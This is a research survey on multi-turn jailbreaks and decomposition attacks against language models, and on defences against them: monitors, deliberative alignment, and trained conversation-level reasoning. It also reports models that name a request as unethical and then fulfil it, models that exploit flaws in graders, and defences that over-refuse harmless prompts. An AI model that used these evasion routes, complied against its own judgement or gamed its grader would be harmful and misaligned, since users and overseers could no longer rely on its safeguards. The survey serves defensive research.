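# Detecting harmful intent spread over many turns or split into harmless-looking requests

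## How a harmful goal can be spread over turns, sessions and models

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse to help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud, and many add separate filters to catch what the training misses. Both safeguards work best when the harmful purpose is plain from the request. A person can hide that purpose by approaching the subject in small steps, or by asking for the parts of a harmful task one at a time, so that each message looks like something a student or an engineer might send. Detecting the intent then means inferring it from a series of messages, few or none of which would justify a refusal alone.

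A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is one conversation, and the model can read its earlier turns when replying, so a question in turn nine can build on an answer from turn two. A new session normally starts without those turns, although some products carry over memory from earlier sessions. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a task on safety grounds, and the refusal rate is the share of tasks it declines this way.

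### Gradual escalation and decomposition

A harmless example shows the two main ways of spreading a goal. Maria's friends are planning a surprise party for her on Saturday and have all promised to keep it secret. Maria suspects something, but nobody will tell her if she asks outright.

She could chat with one friend, Tom, about the weekend. When Tom mentions that he is busy on Saturday, she asks what he is doing, then whether anyone she knows will be there. Each question follows naturally from his last answer. By the time she asks when the guests arrive, Tom has told her so much that one more detail seems minor. This is gradual escalation, which means moving a conversation in small steps from an innocent subject to a request that would have been refused at the start.

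Maria could also ask Tom whether he is free on Saturday, ask Priya whether she can borrow some folding chairs, and ask a neighbour to recommend a bakery. Tom is busy, Priya has already lent out her chairs, and the neighbour has just ordered a very large cake. Nobody has mentioned a party, but Maria can work out the answer by combining the replies. This is decomposition, splitting a task into parts that each look harmless alone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, specify that the parts together achieve the harmful goal and that no single part achieves it.

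The difference between escalation and decomposition matters to anyone trying to keep the secret. In escalation, the person usually asks openly at some point, as Maria does when she finally asks Tom about the party. Even that question may be only "and what time?", which reveals her aim only if Tom keeps the earlier chat in mind. Decomposition may never involve an open question. Escalation gets past Tom because of per-turn judgment, which means deciding whether a request is harmful from the latest message, with little weight on what came before. Better use of earlier messages would not help against decomposition, because each acquaintance hears only one question. The two methods can also be combined. Maria might ask Tom all her small questions in one evening, in which case at least one person has heard them all.

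### Origins of the problem

In July 2023, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of "mosaic prompts" to research on language models in *LLM Censorship*. A user collects permitted outputs in separate contexts and combines them into something the provider meant to withhold. They concluded that filtering text could not guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, and that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A year later, in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) named these "decomposition attacks" and automated the process to measure it.

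*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, April 2024) gave gradual escalation its best-known name, Crescendo. In this attack, a conversation starts innocuously and moves to content that the model would have refused at the outset.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, June 2024) extended the 2023 argument from one model to several. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A person can give the first to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the second to a weak model that does not. On 300 test tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43 percent of the time, while neither exceeded about 3 percent alone. Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the gap is large. Better refusals by the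 strong model would not have closed that gap, because it never had to produce anything harmful.

### Three observation scopes

A safeguard's ability to recognise a scattered goal depends first on its observation scope, which is how much of the record it can examine. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 45 published multi-turn attack methods and distinguished three scopes. At turn scope, a safeguard examines only the current message, the reply and their immediate context. At session scope, it examines the full history of one conversation. At cross-session scope, it can link several conversations, or several branches of one conversation, and examine them together.

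| How the goal is spread | In the party example | Narrowest scope at which it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Maria asks outright | Turn |
| Gradual escalation in one session | One long chat with Tom | Session |
| Decomposition within one session | All the small questions go to Tom in one evening | Session |
| Coordinated attempts along several branches | Maria tries another friend whenever one goes quiet, and uses what she has learned | Cross-session |
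| Decomposition over isolated sessions | One small question for each friend | Cross-session |
| Decomposition over several companies' models | Some questions go to people who do not know the friends | Cross-session, if the companies pool their records |

The last row follows from the work of Jones and colleagues. Even if a company links every session on its own service, it may have records of only half of a task split between models. If the weak model runs on the person's own computer, there may be no second record to link.

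Checking the whole session instead of each turn separately can help even when the detector stays the same. In an April 2024 blog post, Microsoft reported that its standard filters had missed the Crescendo attack because no individual prompt was a threat and the pattern was clear only when the prompts were combined. Microsoft then passed the earlier conversation to its existing detectors and found that Crescendo became significantly less effective, though it gave no figures.

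The evidence for the cross-session rows is thinner. Li and colleagues reached those conclusions by analysing how the attacks work, because they found no implementations of branching or session-splitting attacks suited to controlled experiments. Their reasoning still seems sound, since a safeguard confined to one session has nothing harmful to detect if each session contains only one innocuous part.

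A wide enough scope makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tom, for example, hears every word of his chat with Maria and still gives the party away. A safeguard with session scope also doesn't have to wait until the session ends. Li and colleagues point out that it can update its risk estimate with each turn and call for review once the estimate passes a set level.

### Monitors and their measures

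Either the model itself or a monitor can watch for this. A monitor is a second system that reads a model's traffic and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to assess later ones. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested are language models instructed to rate how suspicious each step of a transcript is, from 1 to 10. The operator picks a threshold, and the first step whose score reaches it is the first flag.

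A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so either figure means little without the other. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at thresholds that keep the false-positive rate at or below 10 percent, reasoning that an operator can tolerate stopping or reviewing only a small part of its harmless traffic.

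A false-positive rate of 10 percent is high outside a laboratory. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases built to study it. In a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts, a monitor with that false-positive rate and 95 percent recall flags 950 harmful transcripts and 100 harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten are right. Among a million users of whom 100 have a harmful goal, the same monitor flags 95 of the 100 and nearly 100,000 harmless users.

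Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that a test attacker achieves against a model. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured it on a standard list of 159 harmful goals in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. Automated judges decided whether a reply had met the goal. They found that the rate depends heavily on how many turns and retries the tester allows, and on where the judge draws the line between partial and full success. Two papers with different limits and different judges can therefore report very different rates for the same attack on the same model.

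Attack success rate can also miss decomposition. In a 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues object that it counts only replies that are forbidden in themselves, so a model could score zero even if its acceptable answers together gave an attacker every piece they needed. The researchers propose measuring how much closer the replies bring the attacker to the correct answer than the attacker could have come without the model.

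### What seven requests reveal

A small calculation shows why keeping evidence from one request to the next can help so much. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 has a particular harmful goal, and that a user sends seven requests, each of which someone with that goal is three times as likely to send as someone without it. These numbers are illustrative, though seven is also the median number of parts in the 582 harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier dataset of decompositions.

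Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest to apply to odds. Before any request the odds that the user has the harmful goal are 1 to 9,999. Each request multiplies the first number by 3. After *n* requests the probability is therefore

P = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 9,999)

| Requests taken into account | Probability of the harmful goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
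| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 6.8% |
| 7 | 18% |

A safeguard that assesses each of the seven requests alone estimates a 0.03 percent probability of harmful intent every time, which is too low to justify acting. A safeguard that combines the evidence from all seven estimates about 18 percent, about 1,800 times the starting figure of 0.01 percent. Because more than four in five users who send all seven requests are still innocent, this result may justify a closer look but is a weak basis for an accusation.

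Multiplying by 3 each time is correct only if the requests are independent evidence, meaning that among users without the harmful goal, having sent one request does not make a person more likely to send the next. Real requests are seldom independent, because people work on projects. A student revising for a pharmacology exam may ask seven questions about the same class of drugs in one evening, all because of the exam.

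Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has a legitimate project that leads to all seven requests just as readily as the harmful goal does. These users outnumber the harmful ones by ten to one, so the estimated probability of harm cannot rise above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, even if the user sends seventy requests of the same kind. A monitor can raise the estimate above that limit only if it sees a request that the harmful goal calls for and the legitimate project does not.

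Dependence can also cause the opposite error. Saturdays, folding chairs and bakeries are all ordinary subjects, but few people ask about all three on the same day without a party in mind. If Maria's friends compared notes but weighed each question separately and multiplied the results, they would underestimate the evidence for a party.

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderator for social networks whose members are AI agents, programs that post and act with little human direction. The moderator first uses an agent's posts to estimate the probability of each of five possible intents, four of them malicious. It then asks the agent up to three questions. After each answer, it raises the probability of the intents that explain the answer better than average and lowers the others. In tests on simulated agents from the communities that supplied its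 calibration data, it flagged about 67 percent of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the benign ones.

Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the answers as independent once the intent is given, even though the answers come from the same conversation. They also fit a weight that controls how far an answer can move the estimate, which guards against some overconfidence. But they fit that weight on cases with a single answer, so it cannot correct for overlap between answers. Their moderator can choose its own questions, which gives it an advantage over a monitor that only reads what the user sends.

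### Four views of the problem

Researchers disagree about the main difficulty. Some think it is goal recognition, which means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. They expect stronger models to uncover the goal, especially reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Others blame safety training, which they think teaches models to judge one turn at a time, so that a model may be able to infer the goal and still fail to act on it. Sceptics reply that gradual escalation adds little beyond repeated attempts and that long conversations succeed mainly by giving the attacker more tries, although controlled comparisons by Li and colleagues suggest otherwise. A further group builds on the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023. They argue that a goal can be divided among several conversations so that none of them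 contains the evidence, and even perfect judgment within each session would miss it.

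## The view that stronger reasoning will reveal the goal

Researchers who treat the problem as one of goal recognition would say that Tom had all the evidence he needed to see what Maria wanted, but inferred too little from it. A model that can read a whole session also has the evidence it needs. It still has to infer what the user wants, and language models keep getting better at inference. If a reasoning model can combine a dozen facts from a long document to reach an unstated conclusion, it should also be able to infer a purpose from nine innocent-looking questions.

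Reasoning also appeals to developers because it does not depend on a list of known attacks. Developers who train a model to resist particular tricks have to train it again when somebody invents a new one. A model that considers what the user is trying to achieve could catch an unfamiliar attack. It could also avoid refusing harmless users, since a close reading of a conversation can identify a student as readily as a fraudster.

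### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI applied this idea to its o1 reasoning models. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught the models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. Under earlier methods, developers used a written policy only to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. It also had to answer immediately, without thinking through borderline cases.

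OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then an answer. A second model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the better ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Since the model can no longer read the policy, it has to learn to recall it. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

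In OpenAI's worked example, a user disguises a request in a simple letter code. The model decodes it, identifies that the user wants to hide something from the police, applies the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. The model does write out the user's likely aim before it answers, but it only had to decode that aim from the message. Inferring an aim from nine messages that never mention it is harder.

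OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing disguised harmful requests, and more permissive with harmless ones. The company presented this as an example of how gains in capability can improve safety.

Other developers have since used the method to copy safety reasoning from a strong "teacher" model into a weaker "student". Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students. The students learned to reason about safety, but that reasoning only loosely controlled their answers. They kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour, and a more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that a student had first answered unsafely got a safe answer more than half the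 time. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have produced before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang cut attack success rates by 28 to 35 percent on average across three tests by picking the answer least like those the student would have given before the training.

### More time to think

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the same model becomes harder to mislead when it spends longer reasoning. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, they varied the inference-time compute of o1-preview and o1-mini, which is the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks and no warning about them.

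Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker added text meant to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. On some tasks it rose at first, apparently because a model with very little time to think could not follow the attacker's instructions either.

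More realistic tests also showed gains. The researchers applied 35 published attack methods to 60 harmful prompts and scored the model on the worst tenth of its replies to each prompt. The score improved almost steadily with thinking time. The researchers also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking. The testers didn't know which level they faced, and the researchers then tried each successful attack at the other four levels.

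| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The human testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but even then they succeeded. The middle three levels hardly differed.

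Extra thinking made little difference in the test closest to this report's subject. An automated attacker had up to 25 tries at rewording each harmful prompt, and it usually succeeded within a few. Zaremba and colleagues explain that the rewording typically removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question with legitimate uses. Answering it may not have broken any policy. They therefore attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the policy and the grader, which still compared each answer with the original harmful prompt.

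That explanation is reasonable, but one part of a decomposed task also looks like a question without any sign of intent. Thinking longer about such a message cannot reveal a purpose that the message does not contain. Earlier turns might reveal it, but the study did not measure gradual escalation, so it does not show whether a model that thinks longer would make better use of those turns.

The researchers also found that long thinking is sometimes wasted. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 percent of cases where the model thought longest than on typical cases. The researchers list four conditions for a safe response, but their evidence concerns only the fourth. The model must tell instructions apart from other text, clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases.

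Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 smaller open models. They varied the length of the models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). One test hid an unrelated instruction inside a document and told the model to ignore any such instruction. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored it about 35 percent of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75 percent with the longest. Longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent of them at every length. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, which limits what longer reasoning can settle. Both studies are consistent with the idea that extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but helps much less when the difficulty is deciding whether the rule applies.

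### A separate step for assessing harm

If more reasoning is not enough, the order of the reasoning may matter. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models usually restate a problem and then solve it. The researchers trained a model, R1-ALT, to assess harm between those two steps. It restates the request, writes a sentence on whether the request is harmful and why, and then either refuses or solves it. They used only 1,000 training examples, about 900 of them harmful. When they left the assessment step out of the training, the average harmful-response rate rose from 14.3 to 31.5 percent in one model and from 4.8 to 15.6 percent in another.

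They then tested whether this training, which used single requests, carried over to gradual escalation. GPT-4o played the attacker and had up to eight turns to reach each goal. The base models, smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1, gave a harmful response in 52.5 percent of conversations, compared with 15 percent for R1-ALT. For two other safety-trained versions, the rate was 32.5 percent (SafeChain) and 22.5 percent (STAR-1, which follows the deliberative approach).

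Each of those percentages rests on 40 conversations, made up of ten goals at four model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Base R1 | SafeChain | STAR-1 | R1-ALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 8 billion | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 14 billion | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 32 billion | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
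| All | 21 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The drop from 21 harmful conversations to 6 is too large to be chance. The lead over STAR-1 is three conversations, which could easily be chance, and STAR-1 did better at the two smaller sizes. Some of the ten goals are also mild, such as a rant about inflation full of swearing, so the totals are weak evidence about the most serious requests. The larger base models complied slightly more often than the smaller ones, which is discouraging for anyone who expects scale alone to solve the problem.

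A model that recognises where a conversation is heading should refuse before the final request. The researchers say that R1-ALT refuses when the conversation first turns towards harm. This may be correct, but their only evidence is one example, which is not enough to establish it. In that example, the model refuses when a general question about psychology gives way to a more pointed one. The researchers do not tally the turns at which it refused across the 40 conversations, and the smallest R1-ALT model failed on the same goal as the one in the example.

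R1-ALT also refused between 11 and 32 percent of harmless prompts at these four sizes, while the base models refused fewer than 1 percent. Training on 3,000 examples lowered the refusal rate to 2.4 percent in the two models the team retrained.

### Reasoning about the whole conversation

R1-ALT learned to judge requests, and any skill with conversations was a by-product. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model directly on conversations. Before each reply, the model rereads the conversation and lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as a steady narrowing towards something harmful. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading and for a harmful one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. From these it gives an overall risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously without specifics at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

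Scoring both the harmful and harmless readings resembles the calculation with seven requests, which depended on how much better the harmful goal explained a request than an innocent one did. The scores are ratings, not probabilities, but they allow a similar comparison. When the harmful reading scored a middling 5 or 6, the model moved from refusing to answering as the harmless reading's score rose.

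Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments it learned from. Reinforcement learning penalized the model as heavily for refusing a harmless request as for answering it with harmful content. The researchers then tested the model against seven kinds of multi-turn attack, which pursued 120 harmful goals kept out of training.

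| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Reminder to consider the whole conversation | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| X-Guard (trained on attack conversations, no explicit reasoning) | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| STAIR (trained to reason about single requests) | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The second row tests whether instructions alone are enough. A prompt reminded the untrained model to review all the turns and ask what the user ultimately wanted. This helped considerably, but it also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Training achieved a lower attack success rate without that side effect. The same training reduced the attack success rate against a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0 to 13.8 percent.

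TRACE's margin over STAIR shrinks on the two attack types, out of seven, that did not appear in its training. Those attacks succeeded against TRACE 20.0 and 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 and 20.0 percent for STAIR, a combined difference of about six goals out of 240. STAIR did better against Crescendo, the best-known form of gradual escalation, which succeeded 10.0 percent of the time against STAIR and 14.2 percent against TRACE. But STAIR gets some of its resistance by refusing nearly half of the harmless prompts, so TRACE's clearest advantage is in telling harmful users from harmless ones.

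Unlike the R1-ALT team, Miah and colleagues report behaviour turn by turn. Under attack, TRACE answered normally 97 percent of the time at turn 1 and refused 76 percent of the time at turn 7. It flagged signs of manipulation in 4 percent of first turns and 85 percent of seventh turns, but almost never in harmless conversations. Some of the attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so conversations in which the model was already resisting are overrepresented at turn 7. Even so, one would expect this pattern from a model that accumulates evidence, and it is the best support for this view among the defences described here. The researchers warn that an attacker who knew the 11 signs could try to avoid them.

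### Solving the task and questioning the purpose

The main objection is that reasoning about a task is different from reasoning about why someone wants it done. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who asked or why. A model can become much better at such work without practising how to infer a person's purpose, and the improvement may only make it more useful to people with harmful goals.

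There is good evidence that reasoning models can recognise a harmful request and still fulfil it. In preliminary tests for R1-ALT, In and colleagues asked models to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models both separated the two almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models then fulfilled the harmful requests at a high rate. Telling them to consider harm first did not solve the problem. One model wrote that a request was unethical and then carried it out because the user had asked. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked signs of refusal inside poorly aligned reasoning models and found that these signs stayed strong through the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

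Sometimes a model doesn't consider the purpose of a request at all. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a case in which a user presented a request as material for a game. The model accepted this, and its reasoning looked fairly innocuous. The harm appeared only in the final answer. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which forcing models to reason more briefly made their answers less harmful.

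These studies mostly concern requests whose harm is visible in a single message. The objection is stronger if it also holds for goals that a model must piece together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) reports that models can often reconstruct such a goal and still fail to refuse it, although more reasoning effort helps.

Defenders of the view can answer that models clearly have the ability and need little training to direct it. A thousand examples changed R1-ALT's behaviour, and Yin and colleagues obtained comparable safety gains with 1.7 percent of the usual safety training data by choosing the examples with the sharpest drop. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the improvement came from training models to apply their reasoning to the user's purpose. Nothing in these results suggests that better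 reasoning alone would have led them to do this.

### Predictions for future models

If this view is correct, tests should show that newer models and models given more time to think refuse more of the harmful goals that users approach gradually, as long as the whole conversation is visible. These models should also refuse earlier, as the direction becomes clear, without turning away more harmless users. A model that refuses everything sensitive would do well at refusing harmful goals but would turn away too many harmless users.

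Safety reasoning learned on single requests should also carry over to conversations, as it partly did for R1-ALT and STAIR. The benefit should grow as models improve, because a stronger model can infer more from the same earlier turns. So far the evidence for that trend is indirect. The OpenAI study used models from 2024, and the R1-ALT and TRACE experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

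The view does not cover requests that arrive in separate sessions. Within one session, the strongest evidence against it would be a model that correctly names the user's goal when a tester asks, but keeps helping the user when not asked to identify the goal.

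## The view that safety training teaches models to judge one turn at a time

If a model can name the user's goal when a tester asks but otherwise keeps helping, it already reasons well enough and needs to learn to consider that goal without being asked. Researchers who attribute the problem to safety training think many models are like this, because training has taught them to refuse based on the wording of the latest message.

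### Training on single requests

Suppose Tom's friends had prepared him by asking "Is there a party on Saturday?" fifty times and praising him whenever he changed the subject. He would handle that question well, but he would have had no practice at noticing when a chat about his weekend was leading up to it.

In much safety training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, often add an answer the model should avoid, and train the model to prefer the refusal. The request is usually a single message that states its purpose. A model can do well on these examples by learning which wording calls for a refusal, and nothing in the data discourages that shortcut. The leading developers do not publish all their safety data, so this description rests mainly on public datasets and open models.

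Good results on single requests don't guarantee safe behaviour in conversations, as Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026) prove in a paper on a training method called TRACE (unrelated to the TRACE of Miah and colleagues). Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's behaviour is from the training examples. Two models can have the same loss on single requests even if one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does, because the conversation isn't among the examples used to calculate the loss. The proof applies to any finite set of examples, including examples of conversations, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

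Experiments in the same paper suggest that this does happen. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400 single-request examples with each of seven existing methods. Five of the seven made the model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, on average. Every existing method tested on Qwen-3.6-27B made it more vulnerable, raising the average attack success rate from 47 percent to between 55 and 59 percent. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that handle images as well as text. Models trained on single turns looked very safe on fixed test questions but did far worse in live conversations.

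The argument is also that models already have the ability they need. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence for conversations, builds on an earlier finding that models identify harmful content better when evaluating text than when writing it. The small model that Miah and colleagues trained is also good evidence, because a few thousand conversations were enough to make it refuse as an attack developed, so its size can't have been the main obstacle.

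### Rewards for one turn and for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit if the grader, the system that scores the model's replies, takes no account of later turns.

Imagine that Tom earns 1 point for every friendly answer and loses 10 when he gives away the party.

| Maria asks | Points for this answer alone | Points from this answer to the end |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing on Saturday? | 1 | −7 |
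| Will anyone I know be there? | 1 | −8 |
| Is it somebody's birthday? | 1 | −9 |
| When do the guests arrive? | −10 | −10 |

If Tom learns from the middle column, he becomes more likely to give the first three answers and less likely to give the fourth, but he never learns to avoid the steps that led to the fourth. If the grader reads only Maria's last question, "and what time?", even the fourth answer earns a point, and Tom learns that the whole conversation went well.

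The last column adds up the points from each answer to the end of the chat. Researchers call this sum the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here rₜ is the reward at turn *t* and *T* is the last turn. Every answer now has a negative score, even the first, which gave nothing away. Training averages these scores over many conversations. An innocent chat of four friendly answers earns 4 points. If 1 in 20 chats that open with the first question turns out to be an attempt to uncover the party, the first answer averages (19 × 4 − 7) / 20 = 3.45 points, and Tom keeps giving it. If half the chats that reach the third question are such attempts, the third answer averages (2 − 9) / 2 = −3.5 points, so he learns to change the subject there, before Maria asks openly.

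Models show this short-sightedness outside safety training too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that training on next-turn rewards is known to favour the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation. In its multi-turn experiments, a grader scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, and every reply received the average of those scores as its reward. The model still exploited flaws in the grader, much as it had in single-turn training, which suggests that rewarding the whole conversation helps only if the grader can detect a bad one.

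A single label for a whole conversation also does not show the model where the conversation became harmful. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *One Turn Too Late* by training a small model to pass or block another model's replies. When they labelled only whole conversations as harmful or harmless, the small model blocked 39 percent of the harmless ones and stopped 63 percent of the harmful ones before the user had learned enough to do harm.

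The researchers then marked the turn at which the replies together became enough to enable harm. Training rewards their system, TurnGate, for passing replies before that turn and blocking at it, and penalizes it for blocking too early, missing the turn, or blocking a harmless conversation. With these rewards, the model blocked 17 percent of harmless conversations and stopped 41 percent of harmful ones early. It also missed more of the harmful ones, 18 percent compared with 9 percent.

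### Signs of harm inside the model

If training has tied refusal to single requests, researchers should be able to see signs of this inside a model. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the text is harmful.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with a method called circuit breakers. The method changes the model's internal representation of harmful content so that it can no longer produce that content normally. Its inventors had reported that single-turn attacks succeeded against the hardened model only 3.8 percent of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues used gradual escalation in 20 automated attempts at each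 of ten harmful goals. An automated scorer counted 54.2 percent of the attempts as successful against the hardened model and 64.2 percent against the original. These rates are approximate, because the researchers found that automated scorers did not always agree with the researchers' definition of success.

They then carried out five successful attacks by hand and trained probes on thousands of harmless and harmful single-turn exchanges. The probes classified new single-turn examples almost perfectly. The researchers applied them to the final, harmful reply in each conversation while varying how many earlier turns they gave the model. The probes classified less of the same reply as harmful when more of the conversation preceded it. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share classified as harmful rose sharply.

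This fits the view well. The hardened model had learned to react to harmful content that follows an openly harmful request, and it represented the same content differently after a gentle conversation. However, the probes gave nearly identical results when the researchers put the whole conversation into a single message, which complicates the idea that models judge one turn at a time. The boundaries between turns seem to matter less than whether the text ever states a harmful purpose.

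Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under three kinds of multi-turn attack, measuring the signal of harmfulness at the end of the user's message instead of in the model's reply. They compared harmful and harmless goals on the same topics, so that topic alone would not distinguish them. Harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones over successive turns, and the signal was strongest when the model had the full history.

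The two results can both be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes, which were trained on single requests, missed the harm, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results from a signal derived from conversations. The evidence of harm may therefore be present in a form that single-request training never connected to refusal. Husieva and Alvarez also found that the internal signal for harm aligned only weakly with the signal that separated failed attacks from successful ones, which they treat as a rough stand-in for refusal.

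That is close to what the training view predicts, but it doesn't prove the view. Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use, and Husieva and Alvarez did not alter the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They also suggest a simpler reason for the trend, that late messages may state the harmful aim more openly.

A third test used gradients, which describe how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a particular output more likely. An existing detector, GradSafe, takes the user's text, computes the gradient for a reply that begins with "Sure", and compares it with the typical gradient for harmful requests. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied this single-request detector to conversations by scoring overlapping groups of user messages and keeping the highest score.

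The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when another model had written the harmless conversations, and 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations. At the threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 9 percent of the model-written conversations, it flagged 91 percent of the real ones.

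| Text scored at a time (Llama 3.1 8B, real harmless conversations) | AUC for 537 attacks written by people | AUC for 149 successful gradual escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One user message | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Three user messages | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The second column helps to explain why per-turn judgment can look adequate. Many attacks written by people contain at least one message that resembles a harmful request, and the detector is best at catching that message when it reads it alone. Successful escalation attacks contain no such message. The detector rated their user turns as less harmful than ordinary conversation, partly because the harmful material was in the model's replies, which the detector did not read.

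Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal when the detector reads more of the conversation. That explanation does not fit the second model they tried, Qwen2.5-7B, where the detector did slightly better with all the messages, though it never scored above 0.59. These results show that a detector calibrated on single requests transfers badly to conversations, but they do not show whether the model itself missed the harm.

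### Effective horizons

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a conversation matters to an attack's outcome. They took successful attack conversations, removed the earliest user messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new session, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that takes the attack as far as the full conversation did.

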